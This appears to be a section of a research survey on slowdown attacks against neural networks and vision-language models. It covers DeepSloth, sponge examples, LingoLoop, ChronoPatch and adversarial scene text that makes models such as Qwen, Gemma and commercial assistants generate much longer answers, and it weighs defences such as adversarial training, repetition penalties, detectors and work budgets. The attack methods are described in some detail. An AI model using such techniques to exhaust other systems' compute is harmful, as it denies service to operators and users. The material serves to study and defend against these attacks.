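Hong and colleagues estimated that a round trip to a nearby server takes about 11 ms. When they split an MSDNet between a device and the server at its first exit, the device sent 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images to the server, for an average network delay of 0.5 ms. Under the DeepSloth attack it sent 96%, and the average delay rose to about 11 ms. On Tiny ImageNet the device already sent 67% of clean images, so the average rose only from 7.4 to 11 ms.

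The CIFAR-10 delay thus grew about twentyfold, although the paper's summary gives 1.5 to 5 times. That range is close to the victim's added delay divided by the roughly 2 ms the attacker spent on each image, which is a different ratio. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the resources the attacker used alongside any slowdown, and name DeepSloth as a rare case where researchers did.

### Slowdown through a surrogate

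All of those results assume that the attacker has the victim's weights. Hong and colleagues also computed perturbations on surrogates and applied them to other CIFAR-10 networks:

| Surrogate | Victim | Efficacy, clean to attacked | Accuracy, clean to attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet | VGG-16 | 0.77 to 0.63 | 88% to 78% |
| VGG-16 | MSDNet | 0.89 to 0.87 | 85% to 73% |
| VGG-16 trained on 10% of the victim's data | VGG-16 | 0.77 to 0.66 | 88% to 81% |
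| VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 0.77 to 0.63 | 88% to 83% |

An efficacy of 0.63 means that a model does roughly 37% of the computation of a full run on average, so the transferred attack makes VGG-16 do about 1.6 times its usual work. An attacker who has VGG-16's own weights can make it do more than four times its usual work. Perturbations from MSDNet slowed VGG-16, but those from VGG-16 hardly slowed MSDNet, even though they lowered its accuracy by 12 points.

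Training the surrogate on more of the victim's data helped the attack. Efficacy fell to 0.50 with a quarter of the data and 0.45 with half, and the paper's fourth figure, 0.43, is presumably for the full set. A surrogate trained on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, did slightly better than one trained on a tenth of the victim's images.

Hong and colleagues also attacked SkipNet, a residual network without early exits that decides, block by block, whether to skip the next one. It normally saves about half of the computation. Perturbations made on MSDNet reduced this saving to about 32% and SkipNet's accuracy from 94% to 37%. Hong and colleagues suggest that early exits and block skipping may share a weakness, but these perturbations disturbed the network enough to cause many errors, so the extra computation might partly be a side effect of that disturbance.

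### Adversarial training against slowdown

Hong and colleagues tested the standard defence by training a VGG-16 on PGD examples, adding the exits, and then training the exits on different kinds of perturbed images. The table shows efficacy and accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Exits trained on | Clean images | PGD on all exits | DeepSloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images (undefended network) | 0.77, 89% | 0.85, 10% | 0.01, 13% |
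| PGD | 0.61, 72% | 0.64, 23% | 0.33, 70% |
| PGD on all exits | 0.53, 72% | 0.47, 35% | 0.32, 70% |
| DeepSloth | 0.74, 72% | 0.82, 14% | 0.44, 67% |
| DeepSloth and PGD | 0.61, 73% | 0.63, 23% | 0.33, 70% |

Adversarial training protected almost all of the network's accuracy against DeepSloth but only part of its speed, and it also slowed the network on clean images. Training the exits on PGD examples lowered efficacy on clean images from 0.77 to 0.61, so the average clean image needed about 1.7 times as much computation as before. Exits trained on DeepSloth examples kept most of their speed on clean images and did best under DeepSloth, but their accuracy was only 14% under PGD on all exits. Training on both kinds of example removed the gain in speed.

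If average computation is one minus efficacy, these figures imply that the network trained on PGD examples uses less computation than the undefended one only when more than about a third of its inputs are slowdown attacks. For exits trained on DeepSloth examples, the threshold is about 7%. Each defence also lowers clean accuracy by 17 points.

Hong and colleagues conclude that a defender may need a safeguard outside the network, such as flagging users whose images continue past the early exits more often than clean images do.

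### Skipped blocks and skipped zeros

ILFO, an attack that Mirazul Haque and colleagues published in 2020, was a close predecessor of DeepSloth. It perturbs inputs to make networks like SkipNet, which skip parts of their computation, use more energy.

Sponge examples, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced at about the same time, can raise the energy use of a classifier that has neither exits nor skipped blocks. Many values inside a network are exactly zero, and some chips save energy by not multiplying by them. *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the attack on image classifiers raises these internal values across the layers, so the chip can skip fewer multiplications. Gu and colleagues caution that the benefit depends on the hardware. Ordinary graphics processors generally don't skip scattered zeros, so an image that produces fewer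 zeros would not take noticeably longer to process on them.

### Longer answers

Attackers have more room to slow down a model that describes an image in words. Such a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and feeds each token back in before producing the next. It stops when it outputs a special end-of-sequence token or reaches the operator's limit, so each extra token requires another run of the language model. *LingoLoop Attack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B took about 33 ms and 6 to 7 joules per token for both short and long answers.

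An earlier attack, Verbose Images, lowered the probability of the end-of-sequence token at every position in the answer. Fu and colleagues found that models are much more likely to stop after punctuation than after an adjective. They measured the average probability of stopping after each part of speech on 10,000 images, then designed their attack, LingoLoop, to lower that probability most where the model was most likely to stop. A second term in the loss shrinks the model's internal representations of the words it generates, because repetitive text had come with smaller and less varied representations.

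LingoLoop runs 300 PGD steps, changes each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels, and needs the victim model's weights. The next table shows average answer lengths for 200 photographs, with answers limited to 1,024 tokens.

| Victim | Clean image | Verbose Images | LingoLoop | Delay, clean to LingoLoop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 86 | 332 | 1,002 | 4.9 to 57.3 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 67 | 395 | 1,020 | 2.2 to 32.9 seconds |
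| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89 | 346 | 798 | 1.8 to 15.2 seconds |
| InternVL3-8B | 76 | 362 | 554 | 1.4 to 9.7 seconds |

The attack took two of the four models almost to the limit, and InternVL3-8B about halfway. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, suppressing the end token equally at every position gave 844 tokens. Weighting the suppression by part of speech raised this to 927, adding the term that encourages repetition raised it to 964, and adding momentum raised it to the full 1,024. Most of the effect came from suppressing the end token.

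The operator's limit on output length largely determines how much an attack can slow down a model that generates text. Fu and colleagues made adversarial images for Qwen2.5-VL-3B under a limit of 2,048 tokens, then raised the limit to about 32,000 without changing the images. The answers grew to about 23,000 tokens, which was 352 to 368 times the length of answers to the unmodified photographs, depending on the photographs used. In a multi-exit network, by contrast, the number of layers sets the maximum slowdown.

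Luo and colleagues needed less access, using the weights of the image encoder and of the layer that connects it to the language model, but not those of the language model itself. They used reinforcement learning to find a text prompt that produced very long answers, then perturbed photographs until the numbers the image encoder passed to the language model resembled those of the prompt. With a budget of 8 levels, the attack reached the 1,024-token limit on three open models and averaged 1,014 tokens on a fourth.

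Reported answers are up to 121.9 times as long as normal, but that ratio is for BLIP-2, which describes a clean image in 8.4 tokens on average. Qwen2-VL normally writes 158 tokens, so reaching the same length limit gives a ratio of only 6.5. Gu and colleagues advise researchers to state the clean value when it is very small, since a large ratio may mostly reflect the small baseline.

### Slowing a text model without its weights

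*ChronoPatch* (Xing, Wang and colleagues) is one of two 2026 attacks that use queries instead of gradients. It assumes that the attacker sees only the model's finished answers. The attack places random patches covering at most 5% of an image, keeps the ones that produce the longest answers, and combines and mutates them. Once a patch works, the attack keeps reducing the pixel changes while the answer stays long, but the patch can still be visible.

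Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, put readable text into road scenes, as an attacker could with a sign. A genetic search assembled each text from five parts: a scenario, a conflict, a demand for reasoning, a formatting rule and a request for a decision. One ingredient was a choice between saving a child and avoiding a collision, and another was a request for pseudocode. The search used only Gemma3, and the researchers then tried the four best texts on other models.

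| Attack | Access to the victim | Victim | Increase over clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingoLoop, from Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 1.83 times the tokens |
| LingoLoop, from InternVL3-8B | None | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 1.50 times the tokens |
| Text in the scene, from Gemma3 | None | Kimi-VL | 1.15 to 2.24 times the delay |
| Text in the scene, from Gemma3 | None | Qwen3-VL | 1.81 to 3.11 times the delay |
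| Text in the scene | Queries during the search | Gemma3 | 2.25 to 6.96 times the delay |
| ChronoPatch | At most 500 queries | ChatGPT-5 | 2.25 times the delay |
| ChronoPatch | At most 500 queries | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.82 times the delay |
| ChronoPatch | At most 500 queries | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.29 times the delay |

LingoLoop's pixel perturbations lost most of their strength when they were transferred to another model. They made answers from the original model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about nine times as long, but the 32B version wrote only 1.83 times as many tokens. Random noise alone lengthened the 32B model's answers by about 19%. Fu and colleagues also tested perturbed images on two commercial models. LingoLoop's answers were longer than those from Verbose Images by 22.7% on GPT-4o and 30.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but these figures don't show how much longer they were than answers to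 clean images.

The readable text transferred better than LingoLoop's pixel changes in some tests, perhaps because any model that reads signs has to process the same words. Random text of similar length barely changed the delay, which stayed between 0.97 and 1.04 times normal. In one example, random text led to an answer of 115 tokens in 8.2 seconds, while the optimised text led to 714 tokens in 47.7 seconds. In the longer answer, the model repeatedly reconsidered a child who was in the text but not in the picture.

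Han and colleagues also printed a sign and photographed it with a small robot's camera from about two metres away in an office. The delay grew by 2.03 to 4.74 times, depending on the model. These effects vary a lot between tests. One text on Gemma3 gave a ratio of 16.75 in a comparison on 100 images, while the maximum from 3,000 images was 6.96. The larger test took medians over repeated runs, whereas the smaller one divided average delays, which a few extremely slow answers can dominate.

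ChronoPatch searches directly on the victim model, so it does not depend on transfer, but the search adds to the effort of the attack. Within 500 queries, it made the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL reach its token limit on 92% of images, but the 32-billion version on only 36%. A finished image may work repeatedly on the same system, which would spread the search queries over several uses.

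On the commercial services, longer answers explain only part of the delay. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers became 37.6% longer, while the wait more than doubled. Xing and colleagues measured the wait from the user's end, so it also includes network time and depends on the service's workload.

### Limits on work

One defence against excessively long answers is to discourage repetition. Fu and colleagues raised a common penalty on repeated words to two stricter values, but LingoLoop still reached the 1,024-token limit at both. Forbidding any repeated pair of words also failed, and it tripled the length of answers to clean images. Xing and colleagues tested a stronger penalty against ChronoPatch. It shortened attacked answers by 45% on Qwen3-VL and 66% on InternVL3, but it also changed 94 and 51 of 100 clean answers, respectively.

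Detection worked only partly. A filter that looks for repeated phrases caught between 36% and 68% of LingoLoop's outputs, depending on the phrase length. A monitor of the model's internal values caught either 88% of attacks while flagging 58% of clean images, or 38% of attacks while flagging 4%. Three safety classifiers labelled all 50 attacked examples harmless, as expected, since they are meant to catch violence and hate speech. When asked to diagnose the repetitive text, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro attributed it to an internal fault every time, even when given the image. This misdiagnosis matters little for availability, since an operator can cut off a runaway answer without knowing its cause.

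JPEG compression, blurring, random resizing and reduced bit depth weakened ChronoPatch. Qwen3-VL's answers to attacked images were 111% longer than normal without these defences and 45% to 68% longer with them. The attack was not adapted to any of the defences, so an attacker who took them into account could probably do better.

Gu and colleagues recommend a work budget, a fixed limit on how much a computationally heavy stage may process. They distinguish limiting a stage's input from limiting its output, and only the first bounds the computation. For example, an object detector proposes many overlapping boxes, then runs a filter that compares them with one another and deletes duplicates. Attackers can perturb an image so that the detector proposes thousands of false boxes. In the worst case the filter compares every pair, which means about 5,000 comparisons for 101 boxes and 180 million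 for 19,000. Limiting the number of boxes in the final output would not prevent those comparisons, but allowing only the 1,000 best candidates into the filter would cut them to about 500,000.

A limit on generated tokens directly bounds a text model's work, provided that it also counts any hidden reasoning, which an attacker could otherwise lengthen. Han and colleagues suggest switching to a short answer or a smaller model when a robot's time budget is nearly used up, but didn't test this. Any such limit can also cut off an honest user whose question needs a long answer.

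An attack that gives a model more work does not always make it miss a deadline. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that raised the number of candidate boxes in a detector from 101 to about 19,000, while the running time rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 ms. This exceeded the 30 ms limit that the attack's designers had adopted for self-driving cars, but the detector found only 18% of the original objects, which an operator might notice. With a milder version of the attack, the detector still found 64% of the objects and took 24.0 ms, which is within the limit.
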